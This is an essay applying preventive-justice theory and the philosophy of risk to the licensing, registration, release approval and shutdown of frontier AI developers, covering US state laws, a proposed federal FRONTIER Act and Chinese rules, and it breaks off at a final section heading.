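# Preventive justice and the licensing of AI developers

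## What licences, release approvals and shutdown orders do to AI developers

Preventive justice is the study of when, and within what limits, the state may coerce people to prevent harm. Legal scholars developed it mainly with police powers, detention and the criminal law in mind. Similar questions now arise for companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, openly argued in 2023 for licensing the most powerful models. Lawmakers have since proposed emergency powers to shut models down.

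Licences, release approvals and shutdown orders can stop a company that has injured no one from training, releasing or running a model. This is hard to justify because an official who refuses a release can rely only on what might happen, whereas a court awards damages or passes sentence for something the defendant did. But if officials wait for harm, damages awarded afterwards cannot help anyone who has died, and the American state laws on frontier models concern incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

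Lawyers call controls that apply before a harm ex ante (permits, inspections, bans) and controls that apply after it ex post (damages, punishment). The distinction depends on timing relative to the harm, not to the company's conduct. A duty to file a safety report is an ex ante control because it exists to prevent an injury that has not happened, even though the fine for failing to file comes after the failure. An order to switch off a model that already has millions of users is ex ante for the same reason.

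### Preventive justice and its neighbours

Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, two law professors at Oxford, did much to shape current thinking about preventive justice. The University of Oxford's *Preventive Justice Project* describes their study, which ran from August 2010 to July 2013. They began by noting that scholars had written at length about why the state may punish people but, except on terrorism, little about why it may coerce them before they commit an offence. Their book *Preventive Justice* (2014) covers, among other powers, police stop-and-search, pre-trial detention, civil orders against antisocial behaviour, preventive offences, indeterminate detention of "dangerous" offenders, and public health confinement.

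The phrase "preventive justice" dates back at least to William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who thought it "preferable in all respects to punishing justice". Ashworth and Zedner do not go that far. They accept that the state can have good reasons to use coercion to protect the public, but they see a paradox in it, since measures that governments defend in the name of security tend to weaken an older kind of security, the individual's protection against the state. The University's list of the powers they examined does not include business licensing, so applying their principles to AI developers is an inference. Its strength depends on how closely a company's position resembles that of the people they had in mind.

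AI licensing partly resembles three older bodies of law. Preventive detention confines people whom officials predict to be dangerous. AI licensing also relies on a prediction of danger, but it confines no one. Prior restraint is a legal bar on expression before it occurs. Requiring approval for each new model is much like requiring a censor's approval before publication, except that models, unlike publications, can also carry out tasks. A precautionary offence is a crime of creating a risk, or of conduct that may lead to one, whether or not harm follows. A criminal ban on unlicensed training would be an example, but licensing also requires an official to decide in advance whether to permit an activity, which an ordinary criminal prohibition does not.

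### Five tools

Legislators have five main tools for restraining developers before harm occurs, and these differ in what they forbid and who must act first. A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish or report certain things, but the developer needs nobody's permission to build or sell. Registration requires the developer to file a statement before operating, but an official cannot reject the filing on the ground that the model is unsafe. A licence requirement forbids the activity until an official grants permission. Release approval is narrower, since the company may exist and train models but may not offer a particular model to users until an official clears it. A shutdown order takes effect only when an official issues it, and it requires the developer to suspend, limit or switch off a model that is already running.

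If an official fails to act, through overwork or doubt, a developer who needs a licence or release approval must wait, while one subject only to a disclosure duty, a registration rule or a shutdown power can go ahead. When a legislature chooses among these tools, it therefore also decides who bears the burden of official delay.

### The state laws

California enacted the first American state law on frontier models in September 2025. The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and a transparency report on each new model by the time they deploy it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert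 an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Analysts for the California State Assembly called the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 contained a kill switch, a duty concerning the full shutdown of a model. CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

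New York's counterpart is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows the Californian text but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours.

Disclosure requirements can restrict what developers do, because both statutes require a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. In New York, the attorney general may seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first breach and $3 million for each later one. If a developer's framework rules out releasing models above some danger threshold, such a release is in effect unlawful for that developer. However, the developer sets the threshold itself and may change it if it publishes the revised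 framework and a justification within 30 days.

New York also has a registration rule, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the administrative costs. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. Unlike under a licensing scheme, the state cannot use the clause to refuse a developer because its model is dangerous. The penalty is $1,000 a day, so a developer that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue at which the rule starts to apply. The rule seems meant to help the state find out who is building frontier models, and it would hardly stop anyone determined to build one.

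Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records a House vote of 110 to 0. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template across the three states. Illinois has the same kind of registration rule as New York, with the same penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The auditor reports on whether the developer complies with its obligations, but the developer does not need a favourable report before it releases a model, so the audit does not make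 the law a licence.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

A more ambitious bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does not fit under any single regulatory tool. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the original co-sponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), its sponsors drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

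Most of the bill concerns disclosure. Section 4 requires frameworks, transparency reports, yearly audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with heavier duties for larger developers. Section 4(k) is a registration rule like New York's, with a specific penalty of $10,000 a day. Section 5 uses the word "license", but for auditors rather than developers. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". That organization would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are adequate, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk.

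An unfavourable report would not block a release. The organisation recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the organisation then gives an opinion on that response. But if it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the bill's shutdown power then applies.

Under section 8, the Secretary may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model on finding such a risk. The Secretary can issue a provisional order before making the full finding, and that order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it on a fresh finding. The developer can demand a hearing on a provisional order, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports it. Because the power covers development as well as deployment,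 the Secretary could stop a model that nobody outside the company has used. The power differs from release approval because the developer is free to proceed until the Secretary acts. The AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's legislative proposals also concern emergency powers.

Section 8 uses the term "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of very large harm. On that wording, a present risk qualifies even if the harm itself is not near. A court might well read in a stricter test, though the definition does not require one.

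Section 9 would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The bar expressly covers any requirement related to catastrophic risk that a developer obtain certification or "other approval" before releasing a model. The bill would therefore prevent states from creating that kind of AI licence, and it would not create a federal one. Its prospects are uncertain. None of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that this Congress does not pass will lapse when its term ends in January 2027.

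### Registration in China

No American statute or bill described so far requires an official's consent before release, and the White House's June 2026 executive order set up only voluntary testing before release. China may have gone further, by way of registration. Loesel (2026) reports in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022, and in 2023 extended registration, together with a security assessment, to generative AI services for the public. Loesel adds that regulators later began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on safety and on conformity with "core socialist values", and believes this turned registration into a licensing regime. Strictly speaking, it would be release approval, because officials judge each service before the public can use it.

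Loesel, a policy analyst, wrote the piece to oppose a similar review in Washington and gives no example of a model that Chinese regulators refused, so the account is best treated as a critic's description of official practice. The mechanism is still plausible. If a company may not launch until officials accept its filing, they can block the launch by delaying acceptance, whatever the procedure is called. New York's clause leaves less room for this, but still some, because the state office prescribes the form of the disclosure statement and may require further information in it.

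By tool, the position in December 2026 is as follows.

| Tool | Rule or proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | California SB 53 | In force |
| Disclosure duty | New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Disclosure duty with yearly audits | Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Disclosure duty with audits | FRONTIER Act, sections 4 and 5 | Bill |
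| Registration | RAISE Act, section 1428; Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Registration | FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) | Bill |
| Licence | FRONTIER Act, section 5 (for auditors only) | Bill |
| Release approval | China's registration and security assessment, if Loesel is right | In operation |
| Shutdown order | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Bill |

### Named or general, company or person

Sections 4(k) and 8 of the FRONTIER Act can both make it unlawful for a company to develop or deploy a model, but they call for different justifications. Section 4(k) is a general rule that applies to every developer above certain thresholds. A company can know in advance whether the rule covers it, and Congress can enact the rule without evidence against any particular developer. An order under section 8 names a developer and a model, so the Secretary must describe the acts or circumstances that create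 the danger, give reasons, and state what would end the order. Evidence that frontier models in general are risky would not be enough. The penalties differ accordingly. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, a thousand times the specific penalty for failing to register.

The line between general rules and decisions about individual developers is less clear in practice. Franklin commended the bill for "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the front of the field, and a general rule that covers so few companies can come close to a list of names. The European Union's rules combine the two by setting a general threshold and, as CSIS explains, letting the authorities designate smaller models directly. A licensing system would too, since the requirement to hold a licence is general but each refusal is a decision about one applicant.

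Licences, release approvals and shutdown orders usually restrain a company rather than a person. Ashworth and Zedner paid particular attention to powers that deprive people of their liberty, and much of the case against preventive detention rests on what confinement does to a human being. When the state wrongly stops a harmless model, the company loses revenue and its customers lose a tool. Those losses may be serious, especially for customers who had no part in the dispute, but nobody is detained. An argument against detaining people on a prediction therefore does not automatically apply to suspending a model on one.

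An emergency order under section 8 would also bind any individual who, with actual notice of it, acts in concert with the developer in the forbidden activity. A person who wilfully violated the order could face up to ten years in prison. They would be imprisoned for defying the order, not because an official had predicted that they would do harm.

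## Whether creating a risk is already a wrong

A company might release a dangerous model and, by luck, never hurt anyone. If the release wrongs people just by endangering them, officials who stop a reckless developer are responding to misconduct, and the objection that they are restraining the innocent fails. If the release wrongs no one until someone is injured, prevention is the only justification for restraining the developer earlier. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly using guns, cars and chemicals as examples. They were not writing about AI developers, so applying their arguments here is an inference.

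### The harm principle

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. Because this harm principle is about prevention, it does not require the state to wait for an injury. Mill held that conduct carrying a "definite risk of damage" falls under morality or law, as does conduct that does damage, and he counted precautions against crime among the ordinary functions of government. But he also thought governments were more likely to abuse the power to prevent than the power to punish, since almost any freedom makes some crime easier.

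Mill tested the principle on poisons, which people buy for honest purposes as well as for murder. He accepted a warning label and a register in which the seller would record the buyer's name, address and purpose. He rejected a rule requiring every buyer to produce a doctor's certificate, because it would always add expense and would sometimes keep poison from people with a lawful use for it. Applied to AI, this reasoning favours disclosure and registration over licensing. But AI could cause harm on a larger scale. One buyer's arsenic threatened a household, and Mill might have accepted the certificate if a single sale could have killed thousands.

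Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, developed the harm principle in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, whose first volume is *Harm to Others* (1984). Bowen (2022) contrasts Mill's version of the principle with Feinberg's in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*. For Mill, the state may restrict conduct only if that conduct would have harmed others. For Feinberg, the fact that a law prevents harm always counts in its favour, though other considerations may count against it. A licence requirement also binds developers whose models would harm nobody, so it is hard to justify under Mill's version as Bowen states it, unless "harm" includes risk. Feinberg's version can support the requirement as a whole, since it may still prevent harm.

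Where harm is uncertain, Feinberg asked legislators to consider both its size and its probability. The more serious the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the law may forbid the conduct. Legislators must also consider the value of the conduct to the person who wants to engage in it and to everyone else. On this test, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people would be a candidate for restraint, even though probably nobody would die.

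The obvious way to combine size and probability is to multiply them, which here gives ten expected deaths. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) explains that such a figure is a good guide when there are enough cases for chance variation to average out. If seat belts cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 to 300 a year, they will save about 100 people a year, because there are so many accidents. In a single choice between a 0.001 chance of killing 50 people and a 0.1 chance of killing one, the expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, but nobody can know beforehand which option will kill fewer. Hansson thinks that no number of other decisions could average out the loss from the most extreme events, such as nuclear war. The catastrophes that legislators fear from frontier models are also rare and extreme, so expected deaths cannot settle how to weigh them.

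Consent limits Feinberg's principle. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson notes that a risk someone voluntarily accepts never gives the state a good reason to protect that person through the criminal law. Subscribers who agree to a chatbot's terms may have accepted some risks to themselves, but they cannot accept the risk of an engineered epidemic on their neighbours' behalf.

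Mill and Feinberg thus both allow some restraint before anyone gets hurt. Neither principle, however, tells us whether the developer has already wronged anyone.

### Whether risk is a harm in itself

Bowen imagines a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. The gun does not fire, and the woman never does it again. Philosophers call this a pure risk imposition because the danger passes without injury. Almost everyone agrees that the woman did something wrong. If risk were itself a harm, the wrong would be easy to explain, and an official who suspended a reckless developer's model would be ending a harm already under way.

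Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, separates two ideas that people often confuse. One is that risk has harmful consequences, as when the housemate finds out and is too frightened to sleep at home. The other is that being at risk is bad for her whatever the consequences. Only the second idea covers the housemate who never finds out, or a public that doesn't know what a model can do.

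Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that risk is itself a harm because people want not to be at risk. If a person's life goes worse when others frustrate her desires, then exposing her to danger makes her worse off even if nothing happens. Perry (2007), in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights*, replies that people can prefer almost anything, including danger. This creates a practical difficulty for AI, because some of the people a release endangers would gladly run the risk to get the product and others would not. On Finkelstein's account, the same release would therefore harm some of them and not others.

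Oberdiek, in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), adds that people often want what is bad for them. Finkelstein's defenders could count only the desires people would have if they knew all the facts, but someone who knew all the facts would know whether the gun was going to fire, and so would see no risk to dislike. Bowen thinks this reply is too quick, because a person can know that she has a cherry allergy that flares up half the time without knowing whether it will flare up today. Bowen still rejects the desire account on other grounds. Zhou defends it in *Undesirably risky affairs* but concedes that it is widely unpopular.

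Oberdiek bases his own proposal on autonomy, which requires a range of acceptable options. A risk takes safe options away, much as a hidden trap in a wood takes away a safe path even from walkers who miss it. Anthony Sebok's review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates the view with a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. On Oberdiek's account, a pedestrian the driver nearly hit has suffered a setback to her autonomy, even though her body, property and peace of mind are intact.

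But the walker who misses the trap crosses the wood exactly as she would have done without it. Rowe (2022), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, calls this kind of difficulty the interference objection, which holds that a risk by itself cannot interfere with anyone's interests. Bowen uses a standard test, on which an event harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The sleeping housemate wakes up no worse off, so by this test the risk did no harm. This seems right. Oberdiek's account is more persuasive when people know of a danger and rearrange their lives around it, but then the fear and expense are ordinary harms, and we need not call the risk a further harm.

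Perry also holds that risk is not a harm, and thinks the idea of imposing a risk depends on moral judgement. The probability of a harm depends on the information used to estimate it, so one must choose between what the agent knew, what the agent should have known, and what an expert could have found out. A developer that runs no tests has no evidence of danger, but it would be odd to conclude that it imposed little risk. The natural reply is that it should have tested. That reply already blames the developer, so officials cannot always measure the risk before asking about fault.

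None of this shows that the woman with the gun did nothing wrong. Rowe allows that a risk can be wrongful without being a harm, and Bowen assumes that the woman's conduct matters morally. In a separate paper, Bowen observes that people in the housemate's position would feel wronged, which suggests that the housemate had a right against what happened.

### A right against being put at risk

*Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) defends the Risk Thesis, which holds that each of us has a right that others not impose risks of harm on us, however small. The right is not absolute. If I need some of your medicine to save my life while you are away, I may take it, though I infringe your property right and owe you compensation. Similarly, someone may impose a risk if the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person at risk.

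McCarthy measures that burden by multiplying the harm by its probability. A 10% chance of a ten-unit harm counts the same as a 1% chance of a hundred-unit harm, or a certain harm of one unit. A greater burden requires a greater good to justify it. An ordinary drive needs little justification, speeding needs a reason such as a critically injured passenger, and in normal circumstances no benefit would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

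*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) uses an example of McCarthy's to argue against a simpler theory, which recognises a right only against high risks. That theory would suit AI developers, because the danger to any one person from any one model may be tiny. In the example, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river, which gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. If the law ignores risks as small as one in a million, dumping in the river wrongs nobody. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person is harmed is about 63%. Under the Risk Thesis, dumping in the river involves a million infringements and dumping in the pond only one, which is much closer to what most people would say.

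With a frontier model, the risks would probably not be independent. A single attack might kill all million people or none, so the chance that anyone dies could be as low as one in a million. The expected number of deaths is still one, as it is for the river if every harm there is fatal, and the model endangers just as many people without asking them. Under McCarthy's theory, both would be wrong unless they did enough good to outweigh the risk.

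McCarthy's theory does not make every developer a wrongdoer. Philosophers often distinguish infringing a right, which can be permissible, from violating it, which means infringing it without sufficient justification. On McCarthy's view, a developer infringes people's rights if its model creates any danger, but violates them only if the model does too little good to justify that danger. A developer that violates people's rights in this way is not an innocent party when it is restrained, even if its model never harms anyone.

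### Paralysis and fair exposure

A right against all risk would seem to make it wrong to use a toaster, because toasters cause fires. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines this objection. Hansson shows that requiring consent makes the problem worse, because you could veto my driving in your town, I could veto your coal fire, and we would end in "a society of stalemates". Appealing to hypothetical consent does not help much either, because reasonable people follow different rules when they choose under uncertainty.

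McCarthy answers that making toast for breakfast infringes the neighbours' rights only trivially, and that the pleasure of eating it is enough to outweigh such a small burden. Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override, since we do not normally think someone may infringe another person's rights for the sake of a snack.

Russian roulette raises a related puzzle. If the shooter picks a revolver at random from a huge number, only one of which holds a bullet, the danger can be lower than that of making toast, yet firing at someone is still clearly wrong. McCarthy suggests that the shooter intends to impose the risk, while the person making toast merely foresees it. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who agrees to play the low-risk game on someone in exchange for a slice of toast. He wants only the toast, but that hardly makes his conduct better. Smith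 proposes asking how normal it would be for the harm to follow, as well as how probable. Roughly, a toaster fire means that something has gone wrong, whereas a loaded chamber coming up in roulette is a normal outcome of the game.

Hansson approaches paralysis differently, by starting from a right against exposure to risk and asking when others may override it. A rule that allows any risk with a greater total benefit would let a factory endanger its neighbours for the profit of people far away. If each person exposed had to benefit from the particular risk, nobody could drive, because a stranger's journey is of no use to me. Hansson therefore considers systems of risk-taking, in which you and I each accept the danger from the other's driving. The exchange need not be like for like, since I may live beside a factory whose product you use while you live beside one whose product I use. Hansson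 also requires the system to be fair, because it might benefit workers in dangerous jobs only slightly while benefiting everyone else greatly. The final rule permits exposing someone to a risk only within a fair system of risk-taking that leaves that person better off.

Hansson's rule answers the paralysis objection better than McCarthy's weighing does, because it explains why drivers may endanger each other without treating the right as trivial. It is harder to apply to AI because drivers exchange roughly similar risks, while a handful of companies create the dangers of frontier models and most of the people exposed create nothing comparable. The public gets useful software and perhaps faster medical research in return, but someone who never sees those benefits has little reason to call the system fair. Hansson describes the rule as preliminary and does not say how equitable a system must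 be.

Licensing could help make the exposure fair if it holds every developer to the same precautions. A reckless developer would then be breaking the terms on which the public tolerates everyone else's risks. Hansson's rule explains how such a company has done wrong before any accident. The rule also gives a careful developer that keeps to fair terms a claim to be allowed to operate.

### When the wrong begins

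All these arguments locate the wrong in exposing people to risk rather than in injuring them, but a regulator decides whether to approve a release before the release exposes anyone. A developer that applies with shoddy tests has asked to expose the public to danger but has not yet done so, except for any risk from models it runs internally or from poor protection of its model weights. When a regulator orders the shutdown of a model already in use, the exposure has begun. The claim that creating a risk is a wrong therefore supports shutdown orders more directly than it supports refusals to approve a release.

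The idea that creating a risk is already a wrong still gives some support to refusing licences. Smith points out that a third party may use force to stop someone from playing Russian roulette on another person, and nobody thinks the rescuer must wait until the trigger is pulled. Preventing a violation of rights is also easier to defend than preventing a blameless accident. But the rescuer can see the gun, while an official with a licence application may be unable to tell recklessness from caution until the developer has handed over its evidence. The wrongness of reckless development can justify refusing a reckless applicant, but it cannot by itself explain why careful companies must also apply and wait for permission.

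### Quarantine as restraint without fault

Quarantine is the clearest example of justified restraint that does not depend on wrongdoing. A traveller who may be carrying a serious infection has usually done nothing blameworthy, yet most people accept that the state may confine them for a time. In *On Incapacitating the Dangerous*, Schoeman (1981) compares quarantine with civil preventive detention outside the criminal process. If officials had a valid standard of dangerousness, they could reassess detainees frequently and release those who no longer posed a threat, and detainees would avoid the stigma of a conviction. Schoeman did not advocate adopting civil preventive detention, given the practical and legal problems.

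The comparison with quarantine suits AI models. A dangerous model, like an infection, can hurt people who have no connection to its source, and once its weights are public, nobody can recall the copies. Officials can retest a model after changes and lift the restriction. The burden is usually lighter than when people are quarantined, since nobody is confined. Ports have long quarantined ships and cargo as well as passengers, and a model awaiting clearance is more like the cargo.

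AI developers differ from people in quarantine in other ways. People do not create their infections for profit and usually cannot choose to get rid of them, whereas a developer chooses what to train and can often make it safer. Douglas (2019), in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, considers whether respect for people requires something different when the danger arises from their choices. Perhaps the state should then reason with them before it uses force, which it cannot do with a virus. Douglas doubts that the source of the danger matters so much, and suggests that the state might owe people reasons whenever reasoning would work. Either view supports telling a developer what is wrong with its model and giving it time to fix the problem, if there is time. Neither rules out forcing the developer to stop, since, as Douglas observes, a central barrier on a motorway does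 not insult the drivers it keeps apart.

The evidence of danger is also weaker for AI than for disease. Doctors can often test for an infection and know how long it incubates, but nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes from frontier models, and a model's danger does not expire after an incubation period. Douglas mentions quarantines that confine everyone in an outbreak area, including people with no known contact with the disease. Each of them is unlikely to be infected, so confining any one of them does little expected good. A licensing rule for all frontier developers is more like this broad quarantine than like isolating a confirmed case. The quarantine analogy fits best for an order against a particular model that has failed a good test.

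Even where the analogy to quarantine holds, it does not show that the developer deserves its losses. Douglas finds no good argument for the suggestion that public health bodies, unlike criminal courts, may ignore what people deserve. If a government quarantines a careful company's model, it imposes a loss that the company has done nothing to deserve. The public's safety may justify that loss, but officials cannot dismiss it by calling the order regulation.

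### The state's two duties

Ashworth and Zedner describe this as a conflict between duties. According to Carvalho (2015), in *Review of Preventive Justice*, their book holds that the state must protect people from harm but also has "a duty of justice" to respect the rights of individuals, including the people it restrains. They worry that the duty to protect usually takes priority, and propose principles to prevent this.

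An example from Hansson shows why protection cannot be the only duty. Gas is leaking in a chemical plant, and the manager can either send in the one competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman reduces the expected deaths from ten to 0.9. Hansson argues that a rational person might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Suspending a model imposes far less on a company, so the duty to protect can prevail more easily, but the company, its staff and its customers still have claims that a count of lives saved leaves out.

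Carvalho thinks that Ashworth and Zedner rely too heavily on the principles that limit punishment, and so neglect the moral basis of prevention. Carvalho notes that part of the case for prevention rests on individual liberty, the same value that people invoke against it. McCarthy's theory would strengthen this point, because if the public has a right not to be exposed to danger, the state protects rights when it stops a reckless release. Officials then have to weigh the public's right against the developer's. They face the same conflict when a careful developer's model turns out to be dangerous, but there is no misconduct to help them decide.

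### Two developers with equal risk

Suppose two developers each released a model last week, and neither model has hurt anyone. Officials establish that the models are equally useful and that each has a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that would kill 1,000 people, or 0.1 expected deaths. One developer spent months on testing, fixed what it could and disclosed the remaining risks. The other ran no safety tests and ignored warnings from its staff, and its model is no more dangerous than the first only because it is less capable.

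Mill's and Feinberg's principles apply equally to the two releases, since the possible harm, its probability and the value of the conduct are the same. If the risk is great enough, officials may restrain both. The second developer's record could justify closer attention to its next model, but that would rest on a prediction about a different release. Finkelstein and Oberdiek would also find the same harm in both cases, because people's desires and safe options do not depend on how carefully someone endangered them.

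McCarthy's theory does no better at singling out the reckless developer. The two releases have equal burdens and benefits, so they are either both permissible or both violations of rights. Intention does not distinguish them either, because neither company means to put anyone at risk.

Perry's point about information offers a way to distinguish the two developers. The risks are equal given what officials know now, but given what the reckless developer knew when it released its model, the model might have been far more dangerous. If a developer's conduct should be judged by what it knew at the time, the reckless developer took a much larger risk than its competitor. Smith's idea of normalcy may support the same distinction, since the careful developer's model does harm only if tested safeguards fail, while the other model had no tested safeguards. Under Hansson's rule, if the system is fair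 and the careful developer has kept to its terms, only the reckless developer has acted outside it.

| Ground for restraint | Careful developer | Reckless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm principle (Mill, Feinberg) | Yes, if the risk is great enough | Yes, if the risk is great enough |
| Risk as a harm (Finkelstein, Oberdiek) | Yes, unless the benefits justify it | Yes, unless the benefits justify it |
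| Right against risk (McCarthy) | Only if the benefits are too small | Only if the benefits are too small |
| Wrongful gamble, judged by what the developer knew (drawn from Perry) | No | Yes |
| Breach of a fair system (Hansson) | No, if it kept to fair terms | Yes |
| Quarantine (Schoeman) | Yes, if the danger is serious | Yes, if the danger is serious |

A legislature that wants to restrain only wrongdoers would therefore have to write a law against conduct such as skipping tests and ignoring warnings, and leave the careful developer's equally dangerous model on the market. If it wants to stop both models, it must rely on the harm principle or the quarantine argument and admit that it is restraining a company that did nothing wrong. That company can reasonably ask for more in return than the reckless one can. If Robert Nozick was right about people whom the state forbids to take risks,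 it can ask for compensation.

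## How a licence shifts the burden of proof, and when that is fair

A licensing law lets officials restrain a developer without knowing whether it is careful or reckless. A careful company with a harmless model has to wait for approval, just as a reckless one does. Whether the careful company can reasonably complain depends partly on what it has to prove, and partly on how the public would fare if developers could release models without approval and pay afterwards for any harm.

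### From the ban to the permit

American drug law shows how a licence works and why legislatures resort to one. In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill shipped a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell. Nobody had checked whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Salvador (2024) uses this case in *Certified Safe* to argue that frontier models now need similar treatment.

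Licensing starts with a general ban. In the United States, for example, no company may sell a new drug without approval, however safe the drug is. The company must apply and supply evidence from laboratory studies of dosing and toxicity, and then from trials on thousands of patients. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have six to ten months to decide. Approval can carry conditions, monitoring continues while the drug is on sale, and officials can withdraw approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in a similar way. In 2024 it grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX, which it had already approved, until inspectors could examine the planes.

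The power to revoke a licence matters because a company could promise to meet certain standards and later abandon them. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) raise this risk in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* and suggest audits and periodic renewals, like the checks some authorities require to show that older drivers can still see and hear well enough.

A legislature must also decide what happens if officials do not answer an application in time. The 1938 act gave the FDA 60 days to refuse a drug, and amendments in 1962 extended this to 180. If the applicant may go ahead once the deadline passes, the scheme works more like a duty to give notice than a licence.

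### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence does not settle the matter. Suppose officials cannot tell from tests whether a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Under an emergency power like section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to show a danger and could not, so the model would stay on the market. Under a licensing law, the model would be kept off the market because the developer could not show that it was safe.

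Malgieri and Pasquale describe a licensed activity as "unlawful until the entity seeking to develop, sell, or use" it has proved otherwise. They think this is fair because developers often have far more money than the authorities that supervise them, and outsiders struggle to see how an AI system reaches its results. If the public had to prove the danger, a company could win by withholding information.

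Malgieri and Pasquale find a precedent in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. An organisation that processes personal data must be able to show that it complies, and they read this as a presumption of illegality that the organisation can rebut. However, the GDPR does not require the organisation to get permission first. A legislature could therefore put the burden of proof on AI developers without making them wait for a licence. Developers could release a model but would have to justify it when an official asks.

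Malgieri and Pasquale would make applicants show that their systems are secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They had in mind uses that the EU's draft AI Act classed as high-risk, such as hiring, policing and border control, so extending their argument to frontier models is a substantial inference. A hiring tool has a single purpose, so an examiner can run it on past applicants and count its mistakes. The developer of a frontier model, which has no fixed purpose, would have to show that the model lacks dangerous abilities across tasks nobody has thought of yet.

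To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure. An employer could test a hiring model that many times on old job applications, but nobody can run 3,000 independent releases of a model to see how many end in catastrophe. The standard of proof therefore matters at least as much as who bears the burden. Officials would in effect ban frontier models if they required certainty, but they would only be registering developers if they accepted a signed assurance.

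Malgieri and Pasquale also argue that early checks are easier on a product's users. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the orders were justified, but many users had come to rely on the services and suffered when they lost them. A regulator that checks a product before release does not have to choose between leaving users exposed and taking away something they depend on. This advantage is real but easy to exaggerate. People also lose out when a useful product never appears, and they are less likely to complain because they don't know what they have missed.

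### Training, internal use and release

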